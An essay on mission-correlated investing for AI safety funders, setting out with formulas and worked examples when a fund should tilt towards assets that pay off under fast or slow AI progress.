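# Mission leveraging in AI safety portfolios: holding assets that pay off where safety money does the most good

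## Why a safety fund's investments might depend on how fast AI advances

Mission leveraging is an investment strategy for donors who hold money now and will spend it on a cause later. It applies when money does the most good for the cause in futures that are going comparatively well, and the donor favours assets that tend to rise in those futures. It is a type of mission-correlated investing. The better-known type is mission hedging, in which the donor favours assets that rise when the cause is in trouble and money therefore does the most good.

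AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, through technical research, policy work and training people to do either. A fund with $100 million for this purpose might expect to spend most of it over the next ten or fifteen years, and has to invest it in the meantime. An ordinary endowment would look for the best financial return at a tolerable risk. A safety fund also has to consider the speed of AI progress, which affects both the prices of its assets and how much good its money can do. The usual advice has been to hold shares in AI companies, so that the fund has more money if AI advances quickly. But if a dollar spent on safety does more good when progress is slow, the fund should instead hold fewer AI shares than other investors do, or own assets that gain value when AI progress falls short of expectations.

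### Timelines, worlds and impact per dollar

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and forecasts differ partly because forecasters have different levels in mind. *Broad Timelines* uses transformative AI as its threshold, meaning a system capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress. A narrower threshold is the automation of AI research and development, when AI systems take over the work of the people who now build them. *Timelines to what?* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives this a 50% chance by March 2031.

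Half of Greenblatt's probability lies after that date, and a fund has to plan for the whole range. That range can be simplified to a fast-progress world, where transformative AI arrives sooner than people now expect, and a slow-progress world, where it arrives later. The two can differ in much more than the date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on AI risk, describes scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world still looks much as it does today, and safety donors are fairly rich from their AI investments but probably cannot spend most of the money in time. In the 2045 scenario, they have had two more decades to learn and save, but the field may be crowded and good uses for the money may be scarce.

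Impact per dollar is the good that one more dollar of safety spending does in a given world. The value ratio R is impact per dollar in the fast-progress world divided by impact per dollar in the slow-progress world, for a fund of the same size in both. If R is 2, a dollar does twice as much good in the fast-progress world as in the slow-progress world, and if R is 0.5, it does half as much.

The size of the fund has to be held fixed because grants have diminishing returns. A sensible fund makes its best grants first, so each further million does less good than the one before. Economists measure how quickly returns diminish with relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). In the standard formula, the value of one more dollar is proportional to W^(−γ), where W is the size of the fund. At γ = 0, the last dollar does as much good as the first. At γ = 1, doubling the fund halves the value of the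 next dollar, and every doubling adds the same amount of good. At γ = 2, doubling the fund cuts that value to a quarter.

The name comes from what γ implies about gambles. A fund offered an even chance of doubling its money or losing half of it would gain 25% on average. It would accept the gamble if γ = 0, be indifferent if γ = 1, because a doubling and a halving cancel out, and refuse if γ = 2. So γ limits how much wealth a fund should give up in one world to be richer in another.

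### What an investor can and cannot choose

Volatility is how much an asset's value ordinarily goes up and down, usually measured as the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Correlation is how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to +1 (in step). The important correlation here is between an asset's return and impact per dollar.

Diversification means spreading money over assets that are only loosely correlated, so that a loss in one asset often coincides with a gain in another. A fund that concentrates on one industry gives up some of this protection, and the cost builds up over time. A portfolio's compound growth rate is roughly its average yearly return minus half the square of its volatility. A portfolio with a volatility of 30% grows about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than one with a volatility of 15% and the same average return.

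A fund can also raise its volatility by borrowing. If it invests $100 million of its own and $100 million of a lender's money in the same shares, it gains or loses twice as much as it would have without the loan, before interest.

A safety fund cannot count on AI shares being underpriced. A price is fair when it already reflects what investors know, so a buyer can expect only the normal reward for the risk. If investors have read the AI forecasts and already expect rapid progress, AI shares cost enough today that further gains depend on progress beating that expectation, and the shares can fall even in a year when AI improves a good deal. At fair prices, a fund gets no free gain from choosing or avoiding AI shares. The choice mainly determines the scenarios in which the fund will have more money. Managers who believe the price is wrong have a separate reason to trade, but so would any profit-seeking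 investor with the same belief.

### How the idea developed

The idea came out of the argument over fossil fuel divestment. Endowments that disliked a firm's business generally either sold its shares or kept a "firewall" between investing and giving and ignored what the firm did. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Brigitte Roth Tran, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed a third option, which was to hold more of the objectionable firm than an ordinary investor would. She gave the example of a foundation that fights lung cancer and buys extra tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares should do well, and the foundation has more to spend when there are more smokers for a campaign to reach.

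Roth Tran called this mission hedging, because it makes the result for the mission more certain, much as a financial hedge makes an income more certain. Roth Tran circulated a first version of the paper in 2015 and published a journal version in 2019. The argument holds only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse, which the paper's formal model assumes. It also does not always favour riskier holdings. A charity that trains unemployed people may need money most in a slump, so Roth Tran suggested that it might prefer assets with less exposure to the stock market.

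Hauke Hillebrandt's *Generalized 'mission hedging'* (2018) extended the strategy to careers, government budgets and AI. Under this strategy, donors who worry about AI might buy shares in technology companies that could hasten dangerous systems, then give the profits to people working against the danger. Hillebrandt illustrated the mechanism with a toy model of climate change. A $1 million endowment faces two equally likely worlds, one with 1°C of warming and one with 4°C. Fossil fuel shares earn it $10,000 in the mild world and $60,000 in the severe one, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 in both. Climate spending buys 10 years of healthy life per $1,000 in the mild world and 100 in the severe one. On average, the fossil fuel shares earn less than the diversified portfolio ($35,000 against $50,000) but buy more years of healthy life (3,050 against 2,750).

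The result depends on the assumed impact per dollar. If those two figures were swapped, so that $1,000 bought 100 years of healthy life in the mild world and 10 in the severe one, the fossil fuel shares would buy only 800 years, while the diversified portfolio would still buy 2,750. In that case, the donor should look for an asset that gains when warming stays mild. Hillebrandt acknowledged a similar possibility, that past a certain point fossil fuel shares might keep rising while climate spending loses its value because it has become too late to act.

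Four years later, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), raised the question with people who advise large donors. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) called for more research on problems that were holding back good spending. In the appendix, a *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky wrote that funders concerned with the long-term future should arguably aim for "more money in worlds where money is relatively more valuable". The example was investments that pay off if AI advances quickly, because today's funders could have an outsized effect if transformative AI came soon. In the terms above, Karnofsky was assuming that R is greater than 1.

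Karnofsky also called this mission hedging. Jonathan Harris, crediting the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, then pointed out that such investing need not be a hedge. It raises the expected amount of good when a fund's returns correlate with its impact per dollar. If money does the most good in worlds that would be bad without the fund's spending, the strategy is a hedge because it narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes. When money does the most in worlds that would already be good, the strategy still raises the expected good but widens that gap, and Harris suggested calling it mission leveraging.

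For AI, the distinction depends on two questions that people often confuse. One is whether slow progress is better for the world, as many in AI safety believe because it leaves more time to prepare, and the other is whether a safety dollar does more good when progress is slow. If both are true, a fund that tilts towards slow progress is leveraging its mission, and it will have more to spend if things go better than if they go worse. Some donors will dislike that even if it raises the expected good. Harris concluded that researchers should focus on forecasting the cost-effectiveness of spending in each scenario, since knowing which scenarios are good or bad does not settle where to invest.

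### Three meanings of "leverage"

Writers on this subject use "leverage" to mean three different things. In finance it means investing with borrowed money, for which "borrowing" is a clearer word. Michael Dickens used "leverage" in this sense in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, when comparing AI shares with a conventional portfolio. Dickens's simulations applied enough leverage to bring both to 30% volatility, so that a difference in volatility would not distort the comparison.

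Mission leveraging is named by analogy with financial leverage. It widens the spread between good and bad outcomes for the world, just as borrowing widens the spread of an investor's returns. It does not require a loan, and a fund could practise it with cash and government bonds if those assets held up best in the scenarios where its money did the most good.

Forethought gives "leverage" another meaning, the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline comes true, regardless of how likely that timeline is. This is close to impact per dollar, but it covers people's working time as well as their money, and time and money may do the most good under different timelines. For example, a researcher who can start tomorrow may do the most good if AI arrives soon, while a donor whose money takes years to spend well may do more if it arrives later. Calling short timelines "higher leverage"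 in this sense is therefore a claim about impact, not borrowing, and it helps a fund choose assets only if it refers to the impact of money.

### The money at stake in late 2026

This question matters in practice because much of the money that may pay for AI safety is now held as shares in AI companies. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) put the charitable commitments linked to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $144 billion at the closing share price on 23 November 2026. That figure includes a company fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts, but not a revocable pledge by the founders worth $112 billion at the offer price. Four days earlier, at about $95 a share, the same commitments were worth $156 billion; each dollar change in the share price adds or removes roughly $1.6 billion. The other large pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation,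 the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Only part of this money will go to safety. "AI Resilience" is one of three initial programmes at the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's staff may prefer global health or animal welfare. Still, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that he expected historically large increases in giving to AI safety, though he warned that the total depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies. Many of the donors cannot diversify yet, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for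 a charitable windfall* (2026).

Safety donors as a group thus already hold a large position that is likely to be worth most if AI moves fast, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason. In 2022 their holdings were concentrated in cryptocurrency, and Karnofsky suggested that some funders should balance out the exposure of others. A fund that can choose its own assets can add to the AI position or offset it, and other donors' wealth also affects what the fund's dollars can do. Its managers need to know in which scenarios a safety dollar does the most good and which assets pay off in them.

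## What makes an asset worth holding for the mission

Even if a fund's managers knew how much good a dollar would do in each scenario and how each asset would perform there, they would still need a rule for combining the two. Roth Tran derived one for foundations that oppose a harmful industry, and it applies equally to a safety fund deciding whether to hold more or fewer AI shares.

### Roth Tran's model

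A foundation wants to reduce some bad activity, such as smoking, and divides its endowment among several assets. A shock then changes the level of the activity and the returns on the assets, leaving the foundation with a₁ dollars and the activity at level b₁. The foundation spends all the money on its programme, which brings the activity down to b₂. The foundation's utility is higher when b₂ is lower, and it wants to choose the portfolio with the highest expected utility.

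Consider moving one dollar from asset k to asset j. The foundation's final wealth changes by r_j − r_k, the difference between the two returns. The value of that change depends on the marginal utility of money, U_A, which is the utility that one more dollar adds in the world that actually comes about. The expected gain is therefore the average, over all possible worlds, of U_A × (r_j − r_k). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So the gain from moving the dollar is

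E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k] + Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k)

where E stands for the expected value.

The expected-return term, E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k], is familiar from ordinary investing and favours whichever asset has the higher expected return. The covariance term reflects the mission. It is positive if asset j tends to beat asset k in worlds where an extra dollar is especially useful, and if it is large enough, the foundation should choose j even if its expected return is lower.

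Roth Tran then used the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of share returns, to separate two sources of covariance. In that theory, a share's return consists of the interest rate on a safe asset, a part that follows the whole stock market, and a remainder ε that is specific to the firm. The share's beta, β, measures how strongly it follows the market: a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to move 1.5% for each 1% move in the market. The covariance term becomes

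(β_j − β_k) × Cov(U_A, r_m − r_f) + Cov(U_A, ε_j − ε_k)

where r_m is the market's return and r_f is the safe interest rate. The part with the betas matters to foundations whose needs follow the economy. One that protects open land, for example, might want high-beta shares if developers build faster in a rising market. The firm-specific part matters to the lung cancer foundation, because smoking can increase without much effect on the wider economy. Ordinary investors diversify away firm-specific risk, since the theory offers no reward for bearing it. A foundation has a reason to keep some of it if the firm does well when the foundation most needs money.

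Only some firm-specific risk is useful in this way. Shares in one AI company can fall because a competitor has overtaken it, even while AI overall advances as fast as ever. That risk adds volatility without giving the fund more money when safety spending does the most good. Many donors take it anyway. *Most donors get risk wrong* describes holders of AI shares who give only to the most rigorously evaluated charities but keep their wealth in a single stock. A basket of AI companies would track AI progress with less of this noise. If AI progress moves the whole market, an ordinary index fund will also track it to some extent.

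Diminishing returns also limit the tilt. As a foundation buys more of asset j, it becomes richer in the worlds where j does well, so another dollar is worth less there and the covariance shrinks. The best portfolio is normally the one where the terms add up to zero, although Roth Tran allows for extreme cases in which a foundation should put everything into one asset.

### When the rule favours the objectionable firm

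The formula favours tobacco shares for an anti-smoking foundation only under Roth Tran's assumption that a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. That can hold for two reasons. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last patch of its habitat, which is far worse than losing the first. Or the programme may work in proportion to the problem, like a campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit. If each dollar instead removed the same amount of harm at any level of the activity, and every unit of harm were equally bad, the foundation would have no mission-related reason to prefer one asset to another. (The working papers print a condition on the curvature of utility, d²U/db₂² ≥ 0, that has the wrong sign for accelerating damage. The covariance formula does not depend on it.)

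If a dollar is worth less when the activity is more widespread, the same formula favours assets that fall in value as the activity rises. This is the case in which R is below 1. For a safety fund, the activity is the speed of AI progress. Some plausible utility functions have this property, so mission leveraging doesn't require a new theory of investing.

The reversal does change the side effects. In an extended version of the model, Roth Tran added three possible costs of owning an objectionable firm: supporters may donate less, the investment may help the firm do more harm, and the foundation's managers may dislike owning it. All three count against a mission hedger who buys AI shares, but are irrelevant or small benefits for a fund that reduces its AI holdings.

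Holding or selling AI shares probably has little effect on a fund's donations or on AI companies' behavior. Roth Tran found that 64% of US private foundations reported receiving no donations in 2011, so most had no supporters to lose. She also cited a calibrated model in which environmentally minded investors had to account for at least 20% of all investment in a polluting firm before it would switch to cleaner technology. A safety fund should therefore not expect to slow AI down by selling its AI shares, and should base the decision on how much money it would have in each scenario.

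The strength of the hedge can also depend on what the fund plans to pay for. Roth Tran contrasted carbon capture research, which does energy companies no harm, with an anti-smoking campaign, which reduces tobacco profits. If investors know that a rise in smoking will bring such a campaign more money, tobacco shares will gain less from the rise, and the hedge will be weaker. By the same reasoning, a fund that pays for technical safety research should have little effect on AI share prices, though a very large fund that campaigned for strict limits on AI could have a larger effect.

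### Covariance as an extra return

Jonathan Harris put the rule into a form that is easier to estimate. The good a fund does is its money multiplied by its impact per dollar, so

expected good = expected money × expected impact per dollar + Cov(money, impact per dollar)

Dividing impact per dollar by its own average gives relative impact per dollar, which is above 1 in worlds where money does unusually well and below 1 where it does badly. The covariance of an asset's return with this quantity can be added directly to the asset's expected financial return. Harris calls it the mission-correlated return:

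mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of relative impact per dollar × volatility of the asset

If any of the three factors is zero, the asset has no special value for the mission. When the correlation is positive, a more volatile asset provides more of this value per dollar invested, but it also adds more financial risk.

This version assumes that the fund's own wealth does not affect impact per dollar. That suits a fund too small to use up the good grants by itself, whereas Roth Tran's U_A already allows for the fund's diminishing returns. *A Framework for Investing with Altruism* (Harris, 2021) treats the mission-correlated return as one part of a "total portfolio return" that also counts financial gains and the direct effects of investing. A companion paper, *Investing for Impact in General Equilibrium* (Harris, 2021), models the whole economy and concludes that the mission-correlated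 return may be the main way many altruistic investors should differ from ordinary ones.

In 2022 Harris and Michael Dickens estimated the mission-correlated return for three cases. One was AI shares held by a safety funder who expects money to do more good when AI advances quickly. They estimated that return at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.4% to 3%. They assumed a correlation of 0.3. If, for example, volatility is 25% for the shares and 13% for relative impact per dollar, the return is 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.13, or just under 1%.

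They estimated a much higher figure, 8% a year, for SpaceX shares held by a funder of space governance, because they assumed that one company could dominate the field. For the remaining case, a risky company in which other donors already had much of their wealth, they estimated −10%, with a range of −24% to −2%. Shares in such a company gain value when the other donors are rich and have already paid for the best grants, and lose value when money is scarce. Harris and Dickens warned that they had not researched the inputs extensively.

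Now suppose that safety money does more good when progress is slow. If the correlation is −0.3 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changes, the mission-correlated return on AI shares is −1% a year. An AI share with an expected financial return of 7% would then do only as much expected good as an asset unconnected to AI that returned 6%. Over ten years, this would reduce the good done with that money by about 9%. A fund with a fifth of its portfolio in AI shares would lose the equivalent of 0.2 percentage points of return a year.

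That figure mirrors the original estimate and has no separate evidence behind it, but it is consistent with a moderate value of R. If fast and slow progress are equally likely and R is 0.5, relative impact per dollar is 2/3 in the fast-progress world and 4/3 in the slow-progress world, a volatility of 33% over the whole period. Because volatility grows with the square root of time, this is about 10.5% a year over ten years, not far from the 13% above. The correlation is harder to estimate, and the cost is proportional to it.

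Other donors' holdings can make the correlation negative even when the speed of progress has no other effect on impact per dollar. In a discussion of Harris's papers under *Seeking feedback on new EA-aligned economics paper*, a commenter argued that donors should avoid assets that rise and fall with the wealth of others who share their goals. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources.) Harris replied that this might change little in practice. If the major donors hold something close to the global market, avoiding their risks is much the same as avoiding ordinary market risk, and the result is an ordinary portfolio. That reply is weaker for AI safety in late 2026, because so much of the potential funding is in shares of two AI companies.

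### Hedging, leveraging and the same trade

Harris set out four cases by combining two correlations. The correlation of impact per dollar with an asset's return decides what to buy, and its correlation with the state of the world decides only whether the result is called hedging or leveraging. For AI, the cases look like this:

| | Asset does badly when impact per dollar is high, so hold less | Asset does well when impact per dollar is high, so hold more |
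|---|---|---|
| **Money does most in worse worlds (hedging)** | Hold fewer AI shares, if money does most after AI goes badly and the shares crash in those worlds | Hold more AI shares, if fast progress is dangerous and money does most there |
| **Money does most in better worlds (leveraging)** | Hold fewer AI shares, if slow progress is safer and money does most there | Hold a slow-AI asset, if slow progress is safer and money does most there |

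Both cases in the left-hand column lead to fewer AI shares, but for different reasons. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a forum question about donors who increasingly depend on AI wealth, makes the hedging argument. It argues that donations will probably be needed most if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, turns out badly. AI shares would probably crash then too, so the donors would be poor when the need was greatest.

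Greater need doesn't always mean more impact per dollar, since by the time a disaster comes it may be too late for money to help. The author also considers the objection that a fall in AI shares would most likely mean that AI had proved less powerful than expected, and thinks the technical evidence is against it. But even if the objection is right, it may not justify the donors' portfolio. If AI disappoints, progress is slow, and if R is below 1, the donors' money would do the most good when progress is slow.

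Harris's example of leveraging by holding less is a patient philanthropy fund, which invests for decades so that it can give more later. Such a fund could spend its money under short timelines, but it has the greatest advantage if it can grow for a long time first, so Harris suggested that it might hold fewer AI shares than usual. The example leaves out that growing for longer also makes the fund richer in the slow-progress world. Whether a dollar invested today does more good in that world therefore depends partly on how quickly returns to spending diminish.

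### A worked example

Suppose a fast-progress world and a slow-progress world are equally likely. Each $1 million of safety spending produces one unit of good in the fast-progress world and two in the slow-progress world, so R is 0.5. Without the fund, the total outcome would be 700 units in the fast-progress world and 1,000 in the slow-progress world. The fund can choose among three portfolios, each of which leaves it with $150 million on average. We ignore diminishing returns for now.

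| Portfolio | Money, fast / slow ($ million) | Good done by the fund, fast / slow | Expected good | Total outcome, fast / slow | Gap between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-heavy | 200 / 100 | 200 / 200 | 200 | 900 / 1,200 | 300 |
| Neutral | 150 / 150 | 150 / 300 | 225 | 850 / 1,300 | 450 |
| Slow tilt | 100 / 200 | 100 / 400 | 250 | 800 / 1,400 | 600 |

The slow tilt does 25 units more expected good than the neutral portfolio. Expected money times expected impact per dollar is 150 × 1.5, or 225, for all three portfolios, so the extra 25 units are the covariance in Harris's formula. The slow tilt also widens the gap between the two worlds from 450 units to 600, which makes it mission leveraging.

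The slow-progress world could instead be the worse one, perhaps because other dangers build up while people wait for the benefits of AI. In that case the starting outcomes are swapped, with the fast-progress world at 1,000 units and the slow-progress world at 700. The slow tilt still does 250 units of expected good, but the total outcome is now 1,100 in both worlds, so the same portfolio is a perfect hedge.

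Diminishing returns reduce the advantage of the tilt. If γ is 2, the slow tilt in the table is no better than the neutral portfolio, though a smaller tilt would still help.

### Who should mind the wider gap

Mission hedging resembles insurance, and the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) presents it that way, since an anti-smoking foundation no longer needs the money if the tobacco industry collapses. Roth Tran went further, claiming that the strategy can yield second-order stochastic dominance, meaning that everyone who prefers more good to less and dislikes risk would choose it. Mission leveraging cannot pass that test. In the example with the better slow-progress world, the slow tilt lowers the worst outcome from 850 units to 800, and a sufficiently cautious donor could reject it for that reason alone.

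A funder who wants to maximise expected good should accept the slow tilt, because it gives up 50 units in the fast-progress world to gain 100 in an equally likely slow-progress world. γ already accounts for diminishing returns, so they are not a further reason for caution.

A donor who is averse to bad outcomes might count a unit of good in the worse, fast-progress world as k times one in the slow-progress world. The donor should then use k × R in place of R. With R at 0.5, the donor should still tilt towards slow progress as long as k is below 2. Suppose the donor's weight on extra good is inversely proportional to the total outcome. Under the neutral portfolio, k is then 1,300 ÷ 850, or about 1.5, and the donor should tilt towards slow progress, but by less. If the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the outcome, k is about 2.3, which is enough to outweigh the lower impact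 per dollar in the fast-progress world, and the donor should buy AI shares instead.

This aversion matters much less if the donor cares only about whether AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 40% in the fast-progress world and 20% in the slow-progress world, and that 100 units of good lower the risk by one percentage point. The neutral portfolio lowers the risks to 38.5% and 17%, for an overall chance of catastrophe of 27.75%. The slow tilt lowers them to 39% and 16%, for an overall chance of 27.5%. The slow tilt widens the gap between the two worlds, but the only final outcomes are still catastrophe or no catastrophe, and it makes catastrophe less likely. Under standard expected utility theory, even a very cautious donor should prefer it.

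A fund that doubts its own estimate of R has a better reason to hold back from tilting. Suppose it thinks the figures for the two worlds may be swapped, which would make R 2 instead of 0.5. The slow tilt would then do 200 units of expected good, while the neutral portfolio would still do 225. A fund that is 70% confident that R is 0.5 should expect the tilt to do 10 units more good than the neutral portfolio, down from 25 if it were certain. At 50% confidence, the expected gain is zero.

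A commenter on *Seeking feedback on new EA-aligned economics paper* suggested a more cautious approach for such cases, which is to compare several plausible models and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In this example, that is the neutral portfolio, which does 225 units under either value of R, while the slow tilt and the AI-heavy portfolio could each do as little as 200. The commenter also pointed out that past data are a poor check on models of transformative AI, which has little precedent. Donors whose wealth is already in AI companies would have to sell some of their shares to hold even the neutral portfolio.

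## When faster progress lowers the value of safety money

Whether R is above or below 1 depends on how safety money does good, and equally plausible assumptions can give opposite answers. Harris showed this with examples from animal welfare in *Mission-correlated investing*. If plant-based meat becomes cheap and popular, the people who still eat meat may be the hardest to persuade, so a campaign's next dollar does less. But the same success may prove that the business works, so a dollar spent promoting it in other countries does more. A donor should buy shares in meat companies if they expect the first effect and avoid them if they expect the second. For AI, Harris left the direction open in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*.

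### Substitutes and complements

The test is still whether the marginal utility of money rises or falls with the mission target. Economists would call money and the target substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Sandbags are a substitute for dry weather, because a town needs them most in a flood. Fertiliser is a complement to rain, because it does nothing for a crop that has died of drought.

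Safety money could be either a substitute for slow progress or a complement to it. Suppose a fund pays to patch hospital software against AI-run attacks. If faster progress brings more attacks, each dollar stops more of them, so the money is a substitute for slow progress, R is above 1, and the fund should hedge. A fund that pays for a ten-year research programme needs progress to be slow enough for the programme to run its full length, so its money is a complement to slow progress and R is below 1.

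In Roth Tran's notation the test is the sign of U_AB, the change in the marginal utility of money when the bad activity increases. Writing the harm left after the programme as y(a, b), where a is money and b is the initial level of the activity, the chain rule gives

U_AB = U″ × y_a × y_b + U′ × y_ab

U′ is negative because more remaining harm means less utility. A dollar reduces the harm, so y_a is negative, and a worse starting point increases it, so y_b is positive. Roth Tran's two reasons for hedging each make one term positive. Accelerating damage does so by making U″ negative, and a proportional programme by making y_ab negative.

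Both conditions can fail for AI. Once catastrophe is almost certain, there is little left to lose, so damage cannot keep accelerating and U″ turns positive. The effect of a dollar may also weaken if AI arrives before the programme is finished, which makes y_ab positive. Either change can make the sum negative.

The value of safety money may also be a product of two factors, as it is in Forethought's account. Money that lowers the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth the reduction in risk times the value of the future people get if they avoid takeover. Money that improves that future is worth the improvement times the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose the risk of takeover is 40% in the fast-progress world and 20% in the slow-progress world, and a dollar buys the same improvement in both. The chance of avoiding takeover is then 60% in the fast-progress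 world and 80% in the slow-progress world, so R for money spent on improving the future is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

For money that lowers the risk, the two factors can offset each other. If a dollar cuts the risk by 50% more in the fast-progress world, but the future is worth a third less there, R is 1.5 × 0.67, or about 1. Ignoring the future's value would put R at 1.5. Forethought guesses that the future is worth most on medium timelines, so this factor need not favour the slowest worlds.

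### A boundary at γ = 1

Dickens built a family of utility functions in which γ alone sets the direction, and *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* relies on the half of it that leads to hedging. The starting point is the standard formula for the value of wealth, W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), whose slope is the W^(−γ) used earlier for the value of one more dollar. When γ is above 1, this quantity is negative and rises towards zero as the fund grows. Multiplying by the mission target b makes a higher b worse:

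U = b × W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for γ above 1

At γ = 2 this is −b/W. The loss is proportional to b, and more money shrinks it, at most to zero. One more dollar is worth b/W², so if AI progress is twice as fast, a dollar is worth twice as much. R is 2, so the fund should hedge.

When γ is below 1, W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is positive, and multiplying by b would turn a harmful target into a beneficial one. To keep it harmful, the formula has to divide by b:

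U = (1/b) × W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for γ below 1

At γ = 0.5 this is 2√W/b, and one more dollar is worth 1/(b√W). If progress is twice as fast, an extra dollar is worth half as much, so R is 0.5. The fund should then short an asset that rises with b. Shorting means borrowing the asset, selling it and buying it back later, which makes a profit if the price has fallen.

Fast progress is bad in both cases, but the recommended trades are opposite. The reason is clearer if we think of b as a price. Faster progress makes safety more expensive, so each dollar buys less of it, which lowers the dollar's value. But the fund can then afford less safety in total, which makes each additional unit more valuable. The size of this second effect depends on γ. Faster progress raises the value of a dollar if γ is above 1 and lowers it if γ is below 1. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and the fund has no mission-related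 reason to tilt its portfolio.

Dickens's AI essay leaves out values of γ below 1, so it rules out mission leveraging from the start within this family. The argument is that a funder who cares only about the probability that AI goes well can never get more than 100%, so utility must have an upper limit, which the standard formula has only when γ is above 1. But a limit only restricts the shape of the utility curve when the field is close to solving the problem. The curve can climb ever more steeply while the problem is far from solved and flatten later.

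Even γ = 2 does not guarantee that a fund should hedge if the value of the future varies. Suppose AI goes well with probability 1 − b/W, where W is the size of the fund and is larger than b, and the future is then worth V. An extra dollar is worth V × b/W². If doubling the speed of progress doubles b but cuts V by more than half, the dollar is worth less in the fast-progress world. So γ determines the direction only within Dickens's family. In general, a fund has to estimate R and γ separately.

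### Research that has to reach a threshold

The AI essay also describes a possibility in which safety work pays off only at a threshold. Transformative AI arrives after some unknown amount of AI progress. AI goes well if a certain amount of alignment research, also unknown, is complete by then, and badly if not. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In this scenario it has no benefit if it falls short of the threshold and no further benefit beyond it.

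An extra dollar then matters only if it gets the research past the threshold for success. Nobody knows where that threshold is, so the dollar's value depends on how likely the threshold is to lie just beyond the point the research would otherwise reach. That probability is highest when success is in doubt, and low when success is either very unlikely or very likely.

The table shows this for a lognormal requirement, meaning that the requirement's logarithm follows a bell curve. If the log standard deviation is 1, there is a 68% chance that the true requirement lies between 37% and 272% of the median. A value of 0.40 means that extra research equal to 1% of the median requirement raises the chance of success by 0.40 percentage points.

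| Research done when AI arrives, as a share of the median requirement | Chance it is enough (log SD 1) | Value of a dollar (log SD 1) | Chance it is enough (log SD 2) | Value of a dollar (log SD 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 7% | 1.30 |
| 37% | 16% | 0.66 | 31% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.40 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 272% | 84% | 0.09 | 69% | 0.06 |

Suppose the median requirement is $200 billion, which *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives as the rough cost of the Apollo moon programme today. With a log standard deviation of 1, a dollar is worth most if the field has spent about $74 billion by the time AI arrives. It is worth about a seventh as much if the field has spent only $10 billion, or as much as $544 billion.

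R therefore depends on how much of the median requirement research reaches in each world. If it reaches 5% in the fast-progress world and 37% in the slow-progress world, R is 0.14, and the fund should strongly favour assets that pay off when progress is slow. If it reaches 37% in the fast-progress world and 272% in the slow-progress world, R is about 7, and the fund should buy AI shares. With 5% and 272%, R is about 1.

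Dickens noticed that the threshold model "might imply that we should mission leverage", but set it aside because the results depend so heavily on the assumed probabilities. They do, but that is a weak reason to prefer a formula with the sign already built in, and Dickens called the choice of utility function a weak point of the analysis. Dickens also said that people tend to think extra research is worth more when less of it gets done, but in this model that is true only beyond the peak.

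The position of the peak depends on how uncertain the research requirement is. If the log of the requirement has standard deviation σ, a dollar is worth most when research reaches e^(−σ²) of the median requirement. The chance of success at that point is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −σ. At σ = 0.5, the peak is at 78% of the median, with a 31% chance of success. At σ = 1, it is at 37%, with a 16% chance, and at σ = 2, it is at about 2%, with about a 2% chance.

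A fund can use this to decide which way to tilt, given how pessimistic it is. Suppose half as much research gets done in the fast-progress world as in the central case, and twice as much in the slow-progress world. R is then below 1 exactly when the central case lies below the peak. At σ = 1, the fund should tilt towards slow progress only if it thinks safety research has less than about a one in six chance of being enough in the central case. If research in the central case reaches 15% of the median requirement, R is 0.29, and if it reaches 100%, R is 4. However confident the fund is about the difficulty, the threshold model never supports a slow tilt when the central chance of success is above 50%.

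This explains some of the disagreement about where to focus. People who think AI will probably go well tend to see most of the danger in worlds where progress is unusually fast, while people who think disaster is nearly certain put their hopes in worlds where it is slow. Karnofsky takes a position between them in *Success without dignity*. He argues that the world is not stuck at the bottom of the success curve and that AI could go many different ways, which is the situation where extra effort matters most. If that is the central case, progress that is much faster or much slower than expected lowers the value of safety money.

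### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

With greater uncertainty, the poor zone at the fast end almost disappears. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses the same threshold but assumes much greater uncertainty, with a rough standard that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. A lognormal with σ = 1 has 75% of its probability in a single tenfold range. Meeting the standard takes a σ of about 3, which moves the peak to about 0.01% of the median requirement, before most research programmes have properly started.

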